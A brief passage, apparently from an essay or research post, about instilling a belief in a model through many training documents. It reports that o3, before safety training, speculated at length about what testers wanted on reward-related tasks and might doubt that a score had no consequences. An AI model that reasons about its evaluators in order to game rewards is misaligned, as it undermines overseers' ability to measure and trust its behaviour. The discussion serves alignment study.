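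The extra belief would also be harder to instill than a preference about quotation marks. Before its safety training, o3 speculated at length about the real purpose of almost any task involving reward, including what its testers might want it to think they wanted. It might not believe that a score had no consequences, even if many documents said so.
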